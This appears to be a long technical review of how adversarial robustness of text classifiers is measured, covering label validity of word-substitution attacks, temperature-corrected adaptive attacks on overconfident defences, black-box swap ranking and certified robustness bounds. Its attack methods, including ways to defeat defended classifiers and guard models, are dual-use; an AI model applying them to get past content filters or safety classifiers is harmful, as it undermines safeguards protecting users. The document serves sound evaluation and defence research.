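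That estimate is too strict for scoring robustness, because one poor swap disqualifies a text even if its label still holds. *Double Perturbation* (2021) tests this more directly by having annotators judge the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym swap. Their answer stayed the same for 85% of original sentences and 71% of sentences the method had constructed to be vulnerable. The attack and data differ from those of Hauser and colleagues, but the gap between the two results is so wide that much of it must come from asking annotators a different question.

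Attacks on defended models may be less likely to preserve a text's meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a manual check of attacked texts, 96% of which came from attacks on an adversarially trained model. Of all the texts checked, only 7% kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. The defence is a plausible cause, since an attack has to try more drastic word swaps when the model resists mild ones, but the check included no matching sample from an undefended model to confirm this.

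### A stricter success rate

Gupta and colleagues measured how much attack success rates fall when invalid texts aren't counted. They fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on MNLI and AG News. They attacked each model with TextFooler, BAE, PWWS, TextBugger (which mixes word swaps with misspellings) and DeepWordBug (which only edits characters). They computed success rates on 100 examples from each dataset.

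They also added a detector, a BERT model trained to tell ordinary texts from TextFooler's altered versions. Let C be the set of texts that the classifier got right before the attack. For a text x with correct label y, let x′ be the attacked version and y′ its correct label. To the usual requirement that f(x′) ≠ y, the stricter success rate adds two conditions:

strict success rate = (number of x in C with f(x′) ≠ y, y′ = y, and x′ passed as real by the detector) / |C|.

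GPT-4 supplied y′. A detector that flagged everything would bring this rate to zero, so Gupta and colleagues also report that the detector flagged 6.61% of ordinary texts on MNLI and 0.83% on AG News.

Attack success fell most where the detector had trained on the attack. TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, fell from 94.9% to 6% on MNLI. DeepWordBug's success rate fell least on MNLI, but it still succeeded on 51.5% fewer examples there and 20.3% fewer on AG News.

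GPT2-XL is still easy to fool without a detector, since the 6% success rate reflects both the label check and the detector. On MNLI the correct label changed in about 40% of cases for three of the five attacks, averaged over the models. The rate was higher for BAE and lower for DeepWordBug, so TextFooler must be one of the three. If GPT2-XL was near the average, about 60% of TextFooler's texts kept their label, and at least 94.9 − 40, or about 55%, both kept their label and fooled the classifier. The label check alone therefore lowers the success rate to between 55% and 60%, and the detector accounts for the remaining 50 points or so.

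The detector's contribution is also the less dependable of the two. On MNLI, it caught 40% to 84% of valid attacks of kinds it had not been trained on, except BAE's, which it caught less often. On AG News, where labels changed in only 11% to 32% of cases, it caught over 75% for every attack except BAE. None of the attacks tried to evade the detector. Each stopped as soon as the classifier gave a wrong answer, whereas an attacker who knew about the detector would keep searching for a text that fooled both. The 6% was measured under a standard attack that the defence had been trained on.

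The label check has its own errors, which Gupta and colleagues put at 10% to 20%. If a judge errs at rate e in both directions and the true rate of label changes is c, the measured rate is

c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e.

A measured 40% then corresponds to a true rate of 37.5% if e is 10%, and 33% if e is 20%. So the main finding still holds, but small measured rates are unreliable, because a judge with a 20% error rate would report label changes in 20% of texts even if the attack had changed none.

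The error also depends on the task. One of the researchers labelled some of the texts by hand and found 35% of TextFooler's MNLI texts invalid, either incomprehensible or impossible to assign to one label. GPT-4 agreed with the researcher on 80% of the rest. On AG News, the researcher rejected only 12% of TextFooler's texts, and GPT-4 agreed on 98.9% of the rest. With 100 examples, a rate of 40% for a single model has a sampling error of nearly 10 points either way.

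### A stronger attack with looser limits

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* introduces GAversary, a newer attack that raises the same problem. GAversary is a genetic algorithm in which each member of the population is a list of positions and replacement words. In every generation it favours the lists that bring the classifier closest to an error, mixes pairs of them at random and adds further replacements. To find a replacement, it hides the word, uses up to four words on either side to look up candidates that suit the context, and picks the one that moves the classifier furthest towards an error. It sets no limit on part of speech or similarity. The table gives the results for BERT on short film reviews, where accuracy without an attack was 84.2%.

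| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Sentence similarity | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 0.87 | 18 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 0.85 | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 0.84 | 133 |

On AG News, GAversary lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%, against 81.6% for BAE, with a similarity of 0.88 against 0.93.

None of these measures shows whether the attacked texts kept their labels, so they can't establish whether GAversary is the better attack or just the less careful one. On film reviews, GAversary made BERT fail on 64.7% of all texts, while BAE made it fail on 47.8%. If all of BAE's successes were valid, GAversary would lose its lead once 26% of its own were invalid. The printed examples don't consistently favor either attack. In one review, BAE replaced "powerful" with "short", while GAversary used "emphatic", which is closer in meaning.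 But GAversary also changed "the screen" to "per screen", and all three attacks sometimes swapped one place name for another. The similarity scores, 0.85 and 0.84, barely reflect these differences.

### Loose and strict constraints

One remedy is to tighten the attack's filters, as Morris and colleagues did with TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9 and between sentences to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. Judges' average ratings rose to about 4, but success rates on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Changing the search procedure had much less effect. On film reviews, TextFooler's search succeeded 10.6% of the time and a genetic search 12.0% under the strict filters, compared with 91.1% and 95.0% under the original ones.

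The few attacks that still succeed can be very convincing. One review began "Skip the film and buy", and replacing "film" with "films" made BERT classify it as positive.

Hauser and colleagues note that strict thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 also discard swaps that their judges accepted. Real attackers have no reason to respect such thresholds. A spammer, for example, may not mind bad grammar as long as the reader gets the message. Any single threshold therefore misjudges the loss of robustness in at least one way. Loose thresholds overstate it by counting texts whose label has changed, and strict ones understate it by excluding attacks that would work.

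The choice also changes how useful a defence appears. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on AG News texts in which randomly chosen near-synonyms replaced important words, then attacked it with TextFooler at five settings. The last two columns below are calculated from their attack success rates and the models' clean accuracies, which were 94.6% without the defence and 94.8% with it.

| Minimum similarity (word / sentence) | Success, undefended | Success, defended | Robustness gain | Cut in success rate |
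|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / none | 88.8% | 55.6% | 31.5 points | 37% |
| 0.5 / 0.88 | 25.0% | 16.1% | 8.6 points | 35% |
| 0.7 / 0.85 | 22.5% | 10.8% | 11.3 points | 52% |
| 0.7 / 0.90 | 11.6% | 7.1% | 4.5 points | 39% |
| 0.8 / 0.90 | 7.5% | 4.5% | 3.1 points | 40% |

The defence prevents about the same proportion of attacks throughout, but its gain shrinks to a tenth of its size because strict constraints leave fewer attacks to prevent. When a harder test also has tighter constraints, the share of the gain kept is therefore misleading on its own, because it makes the defence look as if it has stopped working. The tester should also report the relative cut in the success rate.

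Constraints that look identical on paper can differ in practice. The original TextFooler also has a sentence similarity threshold of 0.88, yet it succeeded against the undefended model 85.0% of the time, rather than 25.0%. Its program compares each new version of the text with the previous one, so small changes can add up to a large one, whereas Hauser and colleagues compared each version with the original text.

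### A checking procedure

A workable compromise is to search under fairly loose constraints and check the labels of what the search finds.

1. Draw a random sample of successful attacks on each model and mix it with unaltered texts. Ask people to label every text without telling them the original label or which model was attacked, and let them answer "impossible to tell". The unaltered texts show how often the judges disagree with the dataset when nothing has changed.
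2. Show the original and altered versions side by side, with the changes highlighted, and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. Include pairs with known answers. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers accepted "good" and "bad" as interchangeable, apparently because both fit the same sentence.
3. Use a language model to label the remaining texts, and report its agreement with the human labels separately for each attack and dataset.
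4. If a text fails the check, resume the search. Merely discarding the invalid text can hide a valid attack that the search would have found next.
5. Report the similarity thresholds, which versions of the text they compare, and the largest share of words that may change. Give results for at least one looser and one stricter setting.
6. Report the rate of label changes, the detector's catch rate and its false alarms as separate figures.

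Automatic quality scores help steer the search, but they cannot replace the label check. For instance, *LBA* scores its candidates on sentence similarity, the share of words changed, grammatical errors and fluency. A text can score well on all four even if "difficult" has been changed to "easy".

Testers need to apply the same filter to the texts that the attack produced against the defended and undefended models. Suppose both models classify 900 of 1,000 texts correctly. The attack flips 800 answers of the undefended model, 200 of them with invalid texts, whose meaning has changed, and 500 answers of the defended model, 300 of them with invalid texts. Without a filter, accuracy under attack is 10% for the undefended model and 40% for the defended one, a gain of 30 points. With a filter that excludes flips caused by invalid texts, it is 30% and 70%, a gain of 40 points. A tester who filtered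 only the attacks on the defended model would compare 70% with 10% and report a gain of 60 points, 20 of which would come from the uneven filtering.

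## Adapting the attack to distorted confidence scores

Some defences keep an attack from finding harmful word swaps, even though those swaps would still fool the model. In text classification, this can happen when training pushes the model's confidence so close to an extreme that the attack can't use it to identify which words matter. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can accidentally triple a model's accuracy under attack, and that a small correction to the attack removes almost all of the increase.

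### Rules for an adaptive test

The general rules for adapting attacks come from image classification. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven scored well because their gradients were missing, random or too distorted to guide an attack. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

The tester first settles on the defence and all its settings, then designs an attack on whatever the defence relies on. Tramèr and colleagues read each defence's paper and source code, formed a hypothesis about why the original attack had failed, and tested it with the simplest attack they could build. Complicated defences often depended on only one or two parts. A common fault in the original evaluations was reusing an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.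 Tramèr and colleagues also recommend trying several search methods, because a measure of progress that is sound in principle can still be hard to search. For example, when confidence scores are extreme, lower confidence in the right class still means that an error is closer, but the attack can't measure the difference.

If a defense makes an attack take ten seconds per text instead of one, but the attack succeeds just as often, the model is no more robust unless the threat model limits the number of queries.

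A tester should also be suspicious of an adaptive attack that does no better than a standard one. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the standard attack, so an adaptive attack that does worse must be faulty. If the two do equally well, the defence may not depend on the part the adaptive attack targeted, or the attack may have targeted that part badly.

The designers of thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, tested it with a weak adaptive attack. The encoding turns the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, which leaves no gradient to follow. Under the attack they built for it, the model kept 80% accuracy. Images made to fool a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, and an attack that calculated gradients from a smooth approximation of the encoding lowered it to 30%.

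The paper's list of warning signs concerns images, but several have close equivalents for text:

- Texts that an attack produced against an undefended model fool the defended model more often than texts from a direct attack.
- Random swaps work about as well as ranked ones, although they do far less damage to an undefended BERT.
- Letting the attack change many more words barely raises its success rate.
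- Some texts survive even when the attack may replace every word with any other word.

### Counting a text as lost if any attack succeeds

The adaptive attack supplements the standard one, and the final score should count a text as correct only if the model withstands both. For a set of attacks A and n test texts, that is

(1/n) Σ over x of min over a ∈ A of 1[f(a(x)) = y],

where a(x) is the text that attack a produces from x, and the bracket is 1 if the model still answers correctly and 0 if it does not. The minimum is inside the sum, so the attacker chooses the best attack for each text separately.

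Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 texts correctly. The standard attack flips 500 of them and the adaptive attack flips 600, including 450 that the standard attack also flips. The number lost to at least one attack is

500 + 600 − 450 = 650.

Accuracy is 40% under the standard attack, 30% under the adaptive one, and 25% against an attacker who can use both. Reporting only the adaptive attack would leave out the 50 texts that only the standard attack flipped. Adding an attack cannot raise the combined accuracy, so the undefended model must be tested against the same attacks, or the comparison will be unfair to the defended one.

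### How extreme confidence hides the important words

A classifier first calculates a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits l₁, l₂, … into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(l_c/T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ/T).

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Lowering it moves the largest probability towards 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. With two classes, the confidence in the predicted class is 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)), where g is the gap between the logits.

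Suppose the gap for a review is 2.0, and deleting one word cuts it to 1.6. At a temperature of 1, confidence drops from 0.881 to 0.832, so the word has an importance of 0.049. At a temperature of 0.05, the scaled gaps are 40 and 32, and the confidences fall short of 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 1 × 10⁻¹⁴. Most models run in 32-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so both confidences round to exactly 1. The word's importance is then zero, as is that of every other word whose deletion leaves the scaled gap above about 17.

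With distorted confidence scores, TextFooler can't rank the words by importance. When no single replacement changes the answer, it also can't identify which one brings the model closest to an error. It therefore chooses replacements with almost no guidance and succeeds mainly when one happens to change the answer.

Raina and colleagues demonstrated the effect with DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short film reviews. They lowered the temperature of a trained, undefended model. This divides all the logits by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged, so the rescaled model gives the same answer as the original on every text. Any swap that fools one model also fools the other, so their true robustness is identical. Yet accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 54.35% on Rotten Tomatoes and from 31.63% to 84.79% on AG News.

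The team also compared how each attack ranked the words of each text for the two models. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For TextFooler on a two-class task, rounding must have caused the difference in rankings. Confidence always rises with the gap between the two classes' logits, so exact arithmetic would have produced the same ranking at any temperature.

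Very low confidence also interferes with attacks, but less. When Raina and colleagues raised the temperature until the model's average confidence on the film reviews was 50.00007%, accuracy under TextFooler rose only to 20.98%. The excess over 50% is about a dozen times the smallest difference that 32-bit arithmetic can represent near that value, which may be just enough for the attack to identify the most important words. On AG News, however, raising the temperature in the same way increased accuracy to 59.17%.

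### Overconfidence by accident

This result can occur without anyone deliberately changing the temperature. Raina and colleagues first noticed it in DDi-AT, an adversarial training method they had adapted from image recognition to text. DDi-AT perturbs the word vectors of each text in several ways and combines the resulting gradients into the direction that should most reliably reduce the worst loss. It then rescales the combined gradient to a fixed length before updating the model.

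That last step, gradient normalisation, causes the overconfidence. The DDi-AT model's average confidence was 99.97% with normalisation and 96.98% without it, about the same as the undefended model's 97.08%. Normalisation also raised the confidence of a model without any adversarial training to 99.96%. The probable reason is that normalisation gives full weight to texts that the model already classifies well, whose small gradients would otherwise have little effect, so training keeps pushing the logits apart long after the answers are right. Gradient clipping, the more usual technique, shortens a gradient only if it exceeds a limit, and it left confidence at 97.16%.

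A developer could easily overlook the problem, because DDi-AT's clean accuracy was 87.90%, close to the undefended model's 88.96%, and its score under attack looked excellent. The problem shows in the average confidence on attacked texts, which was 99.91% for DDi-AT and 86.04% for the undefended model.

### Two ways to correct the attack

An attacker can undo the distortion by choosing a different temperature. The simplest choice is one that makes the model calibrated. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the texts to which it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The procedure has four steps:

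1. Collect the model's logits on a set of ordinary texts with known labels.
2. Find the temperature that minimises the total loss, Σᵢ −log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; T), on those texts.
3. Run the attack on a copy of the model that uses this temperature.
4. Give the resulting texts to the original model and record its answers.

Step 2 works because the loss is much larger for confident errors. The loss on a wrong answer is 16 if the model gave the right class a probability of 10⁻⁷, but only 2.3 if it gave 0.1. Minimizing the loss for an overconfident model therefore raises the temperature until the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. Step 4 ensures that the distortion affects only the search and that every success is an error by the model the defender uses.

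Alternatively, the attacker can search for the temperature at which the attack lowers accuracy the most. Raina and colleagues attacked the validation texts at temperatures of 1 and 10 to see which direction lowered accuracy, then narrowed down the best value with a standard method for finding the lowest point of a curve. They ran this search with DeepWordBug, the attack that edits characters, and reused the resulting temperature for the other attacks.

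Calibration is much faster than the temperature search. It also needs only ordinary texts, so a company that monitors queries would have little reason to block it, whereas the search sends many nearly identical texts. But calibration can fail without warning. On the underconfident film-review model, it left average confidence at 50.00004%, and accuracy under TextFooler was 21.89%, no lower than before calibration. The temperature search reduced accuracy to 17.82%, the same as the undefended model's. Raina and colleagues suggest that the useful temperatures for such a model lie in the narrow range between 0 and 1, which the optimiser struggles to find.

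A tester should therefore compare average confidence with accuracy after calibration. For DDi-AT the two were close, at 90.13% and 87.90%, so the correction had worked. The tester can also run the attack at several temperatures, spaced by factors of ten, and count an attack on a text as successful if any run succeeds. Every success is valid because the temperature never changes the model's answer.

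More flexible corrections may change which class the model predicts. Multi-class Platt scaling, for example, can rescale and shift each class's score separately, so texts that fool the corrected copy may not fool the original. With Platt scaling, the underconfident model's accuracy under TextFooler was 70.33%, compared with 20.98% under the standard attack. A tester who relied on this adaptive attack would have wrongly concluded that the defence was very strong.

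### How much of the gain was left

The table shows accuracy under attack for DeBERTa on the film reviews, averaged over three training runs, before and after calibration.

| Model | TextFooler, standard | TextFooler, calibrated | PWWS, standard | PWWS, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 17.82% | 17.80% | 20.42% | 20.46% |
| Undefended, lowered temperature | 54.35% | 17.82% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
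| Undefended, gradient normalisation | 47.22% | 18.79% | 53.03% | 21.36% |
| DDi-AT | 56.54% | 18.36% | 61.07% | 23.08% |
| PGD, gradient normalisation | 58.02% | 17.73% | 64.45% | 25.20% |
| PGD, ordinary training | 19.92% | 19.90% | 26.70% | 26.74% |

Against TextFooler, DDi-AT's gain over the undefended model falls from 38.7 points to 0.5 after correction. The remaining 0.5 points may be due to chance, since DDi-AT's corrected score varied by about 3 points between runs.

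PGD with gradient normalisation does somewhat better against PWWS. After correction, its gain falls from 44.0 points to 4.8, or 11% of the original, which is still larger than the variation between runs and close to the 6.3 points that PGD gains without normalisation. Adversarial training seems to have made the model slightly more robust, while gradient normalisation seems to have added a much larger false gain. Under TextFooler, though, the corrected model's accuracy is 17.73%, slightly below that of the undefended model. An attacker who can use both attacks would leave the model with at most that accuracy.

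The last row is a control. Ordinary PGD training does not make the model overconfident, and calibration changes its scores by less than 0.1 points. The adaptive attack does no better than the standard one because there are no distorted confidence scores to correct. This rules out distorted confidence as the source of PGD's gain, but the model may still have other weaknesses.

When Raina and colleagues tested DDi-AT on adversarial texts made for the undefended model, its accuracy was 50.00% for PWWS texts and 48.53% for DeepWordBug texts, compared with 61.07% and 66.73% under direct attack. The lower accuracy on reused texts suggested that the direct attacks had overestimated DDi-AT's robustness. As with thermometer encoding, reusing texts revealed the problem but greatly understated it, since calibration lowered both accuracies to about 23%.

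The distortion can also mislead a developer choosing settings. Raina and colleagues trained DDi-AT with different numbers of perturbed versions per text and different numbers of steps to find each one. The table gives accuracy under PWWS and the share of the gain kept, calculated against the undefended model's 20.42%.

| Versions | Steps | Standard attack | After calibration | Share of the gain kept |
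|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 61.07% | 23.08% | 7% |
| 3 | 5 | 55.53% | 31.08% | 30% |
| 3 | 7 | 40.06% | 31.21% | 55% |
| 5 | 5 | 50.59% | 28.08% | 25% |
| 5 | 7 | 31.68% | 29.92% | 84% |

The settings with the best standard score have the worst corrected score. A developer who tuned DDi-AT against the standard attack would choose the first row over the last, although the model in the last row is nearly 7 points more accurate under the corrected attack. The standard scores also varied between training runs, by about 10 points with three versions and five steps and 21 points with five versions and five steps, so the overconfidence probably appears in only some runs.

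### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues then tried to turn the effect into a real defence. They divided the logits by a high temperature during training (200 for the film reviews) and removed the division afterwards. In a two-class task, a probability of 0.95 requires a gap of ln 19, or about 2.9, between the scaled logits. The unscaled logits must therefore differ by about 2.9 at a temperature of 1, but by about 589 at a temperature of 200. The larger gap was meant to force an attacker to change the text much more to bring the losing class ahead.

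With the division removed, a gap of 589 gives a confidence of 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so these models are extremely overconfident and need calibration more than most. Under TextFooler, the method scored 56.62% before calibration and 26.83% after it. Its gain over the undefended model fell from 38.8 points to 9.0, or 23% of the original gain. Clean accuracy was 87.55%, about a point lower than with ordinary training.

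A gain of 9 points is still larger than any gain from the tested versions of PGD, FreeLB or ASCC under TextFooler after calibration. Adding a high temperature to those methods also improved their corrected scores, for example from 17.73% to 24.55% for PGD with gradient normalisation. Raina and colleagues conclude that the approaches complement each other. The figures support a narrower conclusion, because high temperature alone did about as well as any combination. Under PWWS, it scored 31.49%, compared with 29.96% to 31.46% for the combinations.

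The benefit varies considerably between datasets. The table shows DeBERTa's corrected accuracy under TextFooler at the normal temperature and at another tested temperature.

| Dataset | Task | Temperature 1 | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 5.43% | 9.17% (T = 10) |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 20.71% | 23.46% (T = 50) |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 38.83% | 43.92% (T = 10) |
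| AG News, 10,000 training texts | Topic of a news item | 32.33% | 38.33% (T = 10) |
| AG News, full training set | Topic of a news item | 29.46% | 23.50% (T = 20) |

On the full AG News training set, a high temperature made the model less robust, and Raina and colleagues have no explanation for why this result differed from the one on the smaller set. On MRPC, the gain was about as large as the variation between runs, and accuracy fell to 31.88% at a temperature of 50.

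Some of the remaining gain may also be an artefact. For these models, the team reports calibration but not the temperature search, and does not give their average confidence after calibration. A model trained at a temperature of 200 may need a very large correction, and calibration can fall short without being noticed, as it did with the underconfident model. The corrected film-review score also varied by 4.6 points between runs, possibly because the correction worked better on some models than on others. Running the attack over a range of temperatures would settle this.

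### Published scores without the correction

Raina and colleagues recommend temperature scaling in every robustness evaluation, but later work does not always use it. Wang and Lin cite their paper for its finding about illusory robustness and adopt its high-temperature training, which produces the best scores in Wang and Lin's benchmark. They report no calibration step or temperature-corrected attack. They attribute the robustness of these models to softer, better calibrated predictions, but in Raina and colleagues' experiments, high-temperature training had the opposite effect without a later temperature correction.

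Wang and Lin train at a temperature of 10. By the calculation above, a probability of 0.95 then requires a gap of about 29. The method's full name, training-time temperature scaling, suggests that they remove the temperature at test time. If so, a deletion that cuts the gap by a fifth would leave it at 23.6, and the confidence would round to 1 both before and after the deletion.

The two teams ran nearly the same experiment. Both trained BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, which Wang and Lin call MR, at a temperature of 10 and attacked the model with TextFooler at the default settings. Wang and Lin found a gain of 31.3 points, from 3.94% to 35.27%, without correcting the attack, while Raina and colleagues found a gain of 4.9 points, from 21.01% to 25.88%, with a corrected attack. The undefended models score so differently that the set-ups must differ in some other way, so the comparison is only suggestive.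 Still, most of Wang and Lin's gain may well disappear under a corrected attack.

The same doubt applies to their own variant, which raises the temperature slightly when the model is uncertain. It sets T = 10 + 0.5 × H, where H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of uncertainty. With two classes, H is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35 and the variant is almost the same defence as the original.

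Wang and Lin report no corrected attack on their label-smoothed models either, but rounding is less likely to be a problem there. With two classes and the smoothing strengths they tried, the training target for the right class is between 0.75 and 0.95, which corresponds to a logit gap of 1.1 to 2.9. At these levels, deleting an important word should still visibly change the confidence score. This prediction is based on the training target, and a temperature-corrected attack could test it with little compute.

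No one appears to have published a replication of the experiments by Raina and colleagues or a reply to them, but work on images supports the mechanism. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tests classifiers that read marks on ballot papers and often report confidences of exactly 1 and 0. Their gradients are then zero, which the paper traces to the limits of floating-point arithmetic, and an attack with a modified loss overcomes the problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) names saturated softmax outputs as a possible cause of such failures. It finds that two existing checks would have shown that the evaluation of that defence was unreliable. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that high-temperature training makes image classifiers much more robust to gradient-based attacks. Saturated confidence disrupts these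 attacks, so the result needs the same correction as Wang and Lin's.

Robustness training doesn't have to distort confidence. Guard models are classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of language models for harmful content. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains them to be less sensitive to changes that preserve meaning. The trained models were calibrated at least as well as ordinary ones after temperature scaling, although the training did not aim at calibration.

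### When the attacker has no logits

The calibration procedure requires the logits, which an online service may not reveal. The probabilities can be enough if the service doesn't round them. In the two-class example, the winning class's probability rounded to 1 both before and after the deletion. But the losing class's probability rose from 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 1 × 10⁻¹⁴, and 32-bit arithmetic can represent both numbers because it stores very small values with the same relative precision as large ones. The natural logarithm of the first is about −40, so the scaled gap is about 40. An attack that ranks words by the logarithm of the losing class's probability would therefore work without calibration, unless the service showed only four decimal places.

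An attacker in that position can use a method that doesn't depend on confidence during the attack. Some attacks need only the model's final answer, so changing the temperature doesn't affect them. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, rank word swaps in advance. They attack film reviews on either the target model or a similar one and record which swaps reverse the classification. They score each swap by how often it succeeded, how far it lowered the model's confidence, how much it contributed in a simplified model of the classifier, and how well it preserved the meaning. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy", for example, is effective at turning a positive classification negative.

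During the attack, the program applies the highest-scoring swaps that fit the text until the answer changes or it has tried 30. It then reverses any unnecessary swaps. The attack succeeded 99.70% of the time on sentiment classifiers, with an average of 27.49 queries. Enhos and colleagues call it adaptive in the paper's title, but they did not design it for a particular defence or present it as a test of overconfident models. It would suit that purpose if the attacker collected the swaps from a similar model with normal confidence, because their scores would then not be distorted. Swaps from another model may transfer poorly, as the borrowed texts did against DDi-AT, so the temperature correction remains the better test where logits are available.

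## Testing guarantees that depend on a list of allowed substitutions

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, however well the attack suits the defence. A certificate provides a lower limit. It is a proof that, for one text and one stated set of substitutions, no combination of swaps changes the classifier's answer. If S(x) is again the set of texts that the allowed swaps can produce from x, the certificate establishes that

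f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and for which it has such a proof. The proof holds within S(x) even if the attacker knows the defence, sees the parameters or has unlimited queries. An adaptive attacker must therefore look for a change outside S(x), which for most certificates means a word missing from the defender's list.

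### A certificate worked out by hand

Take a classifier that gives each word a weight and answers "positive" if the weights add up to more than zero. A three-word review with weights 1.2, 0.5 and −0.1 scores 1.6. Suppose the list offers eight substitutes for each word, and the lowest weights among them are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3. There are 9³ = 729 versions of the review, but nobody has to try them all. The score is a sum, so the worst version combines the worst choice at each position:

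0.4 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.2.

No listed combination scores below 0.2, which certifies the positive answer.

Now suppose that the attacker's thesaurus has another synonym for the first word, with a weight of 0.1, that is missing from the defender's list. With the same substitutes for the other two words, the score is

0.1 + 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1,

and the answer flips to negative. The certificate was correct and still is, because the new text isn't in S(x). But a reader who accepts the new word as a synonym will still count the attack as a success.

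### Interval bounds in a neural network

Certificates against word substitution go back to Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. They used interval bound propagation, which applies the same arithmetic to every layer of a network:

1. For each word, collect the vectors of the word and its listed substitutes, and record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These limits form a box around the vectors.
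2. For a weighted sum, find the highest possible result by taking the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative one. Do the reverse for the lowest result.
3. For a function that only rises, such as tanh, apply it to both limits.
4. Where the network multiplies two quantities, as an LSTM does, compute the four products of their limits and keep the smallest and largest.
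5. In a two-class task, certify a positive answer if the lower limit of the final score is above zero.

The whole calculation takes about as much work as classifying the text a few times, although the median IMDB review had 10³¹ possible versions.

The bounds never produce a false certificate, but they can be much too wide, which leaves some robust texts without a certificate. The box in step 1 contains many points that match no word. Interval arithmetic also doesn't account for cases where two quantities depend on the same word. Suppose one unit outputs z and another outputs 1 − z, where z lies between 0 and 1. Their sum is always 1, but adding the intervals gives a range from 0 to 2. The next layer has to allow for that whole range, so the excess tends to grow with depth. Jia and colleagues suggest this is one reason their LSTM, which processes a review one word after another, did worse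 than their convolutional network (CNN), which looks at short runs of words in parallel.

Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to have narrow intervals by minimising a mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper limit on the loss. They started with small boxes and gradually enlarged them. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 points. The network also learned to transform the word vectors so that a word and its substitutes fitted tightly into a box. Without this step, no CNN exceeded 52.2%.

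The table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under a genetic attack restricted to the same substitutions. "Augmented" models also trained on randomly substituted texts.

| Data and model | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, CNN | Augmented | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, CNN | Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | Interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |
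| SNLI, bag of words | Augmented | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Interval bounds | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The true accuracy against the most damaging listed swaps lies between the last two columns. For the interval-trained CNN, these differ by 0.8 points, so a stronger search over the same list could lower the score by at most that much. For the augmented CNN, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with over 3 hours for the genetic attack. Interval training reduced the CNN's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%.

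All these figures depend on a fairly short list of allowed substitutions. Jia and colleagues allowed each word to be replaced by up to eight of its nearest neighbours, within a maximum distance, in a vector space adjusted to keep opposites apart. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 24,389 had no allowed neighbour, so for almost half the vocabulary the certificate covers only the original word.

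### Bounding slopes and curvature

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* instead bounds how fast the output can change, using a growth bound matrix (GBM). Each entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the steepest slope of output i with respect to input j, so a change δ in the word vectors can move output i by at most Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|. Training adds all the entries of M to the loss, which pushes the slopes down.

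In June 2026, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added a limit Tᵢⱼₖ on the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes themselves change. Their bound is

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

They call the resulting guarantee tighter, but it can't be tighter for a given model. M already limits the slopes everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding the second sum can only loosen it. A second-order bound could be tighter if it used the actual slopes at x instead of M. Penalising T may still produce a smoother and more robust model, but only experiments can show whether it does.

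Bouri and colleagues tested a CNN and a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics. They attacked with PWWS, PSO and a genetic algorithm. Their main result is a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for the CNN on Yahoo, where its clean accuracy is 63.3%. The figure can exceed clean accuracy because it is accuracy under the PSO attack, measured on 1,000 texts that the model had already classified correctly. They do not report what share of texts received certificates. The 84.3% that the GBM paper calls certified accuracy on IMDB is also listed as accuracy under PSO in Bouri and colleagues' table.

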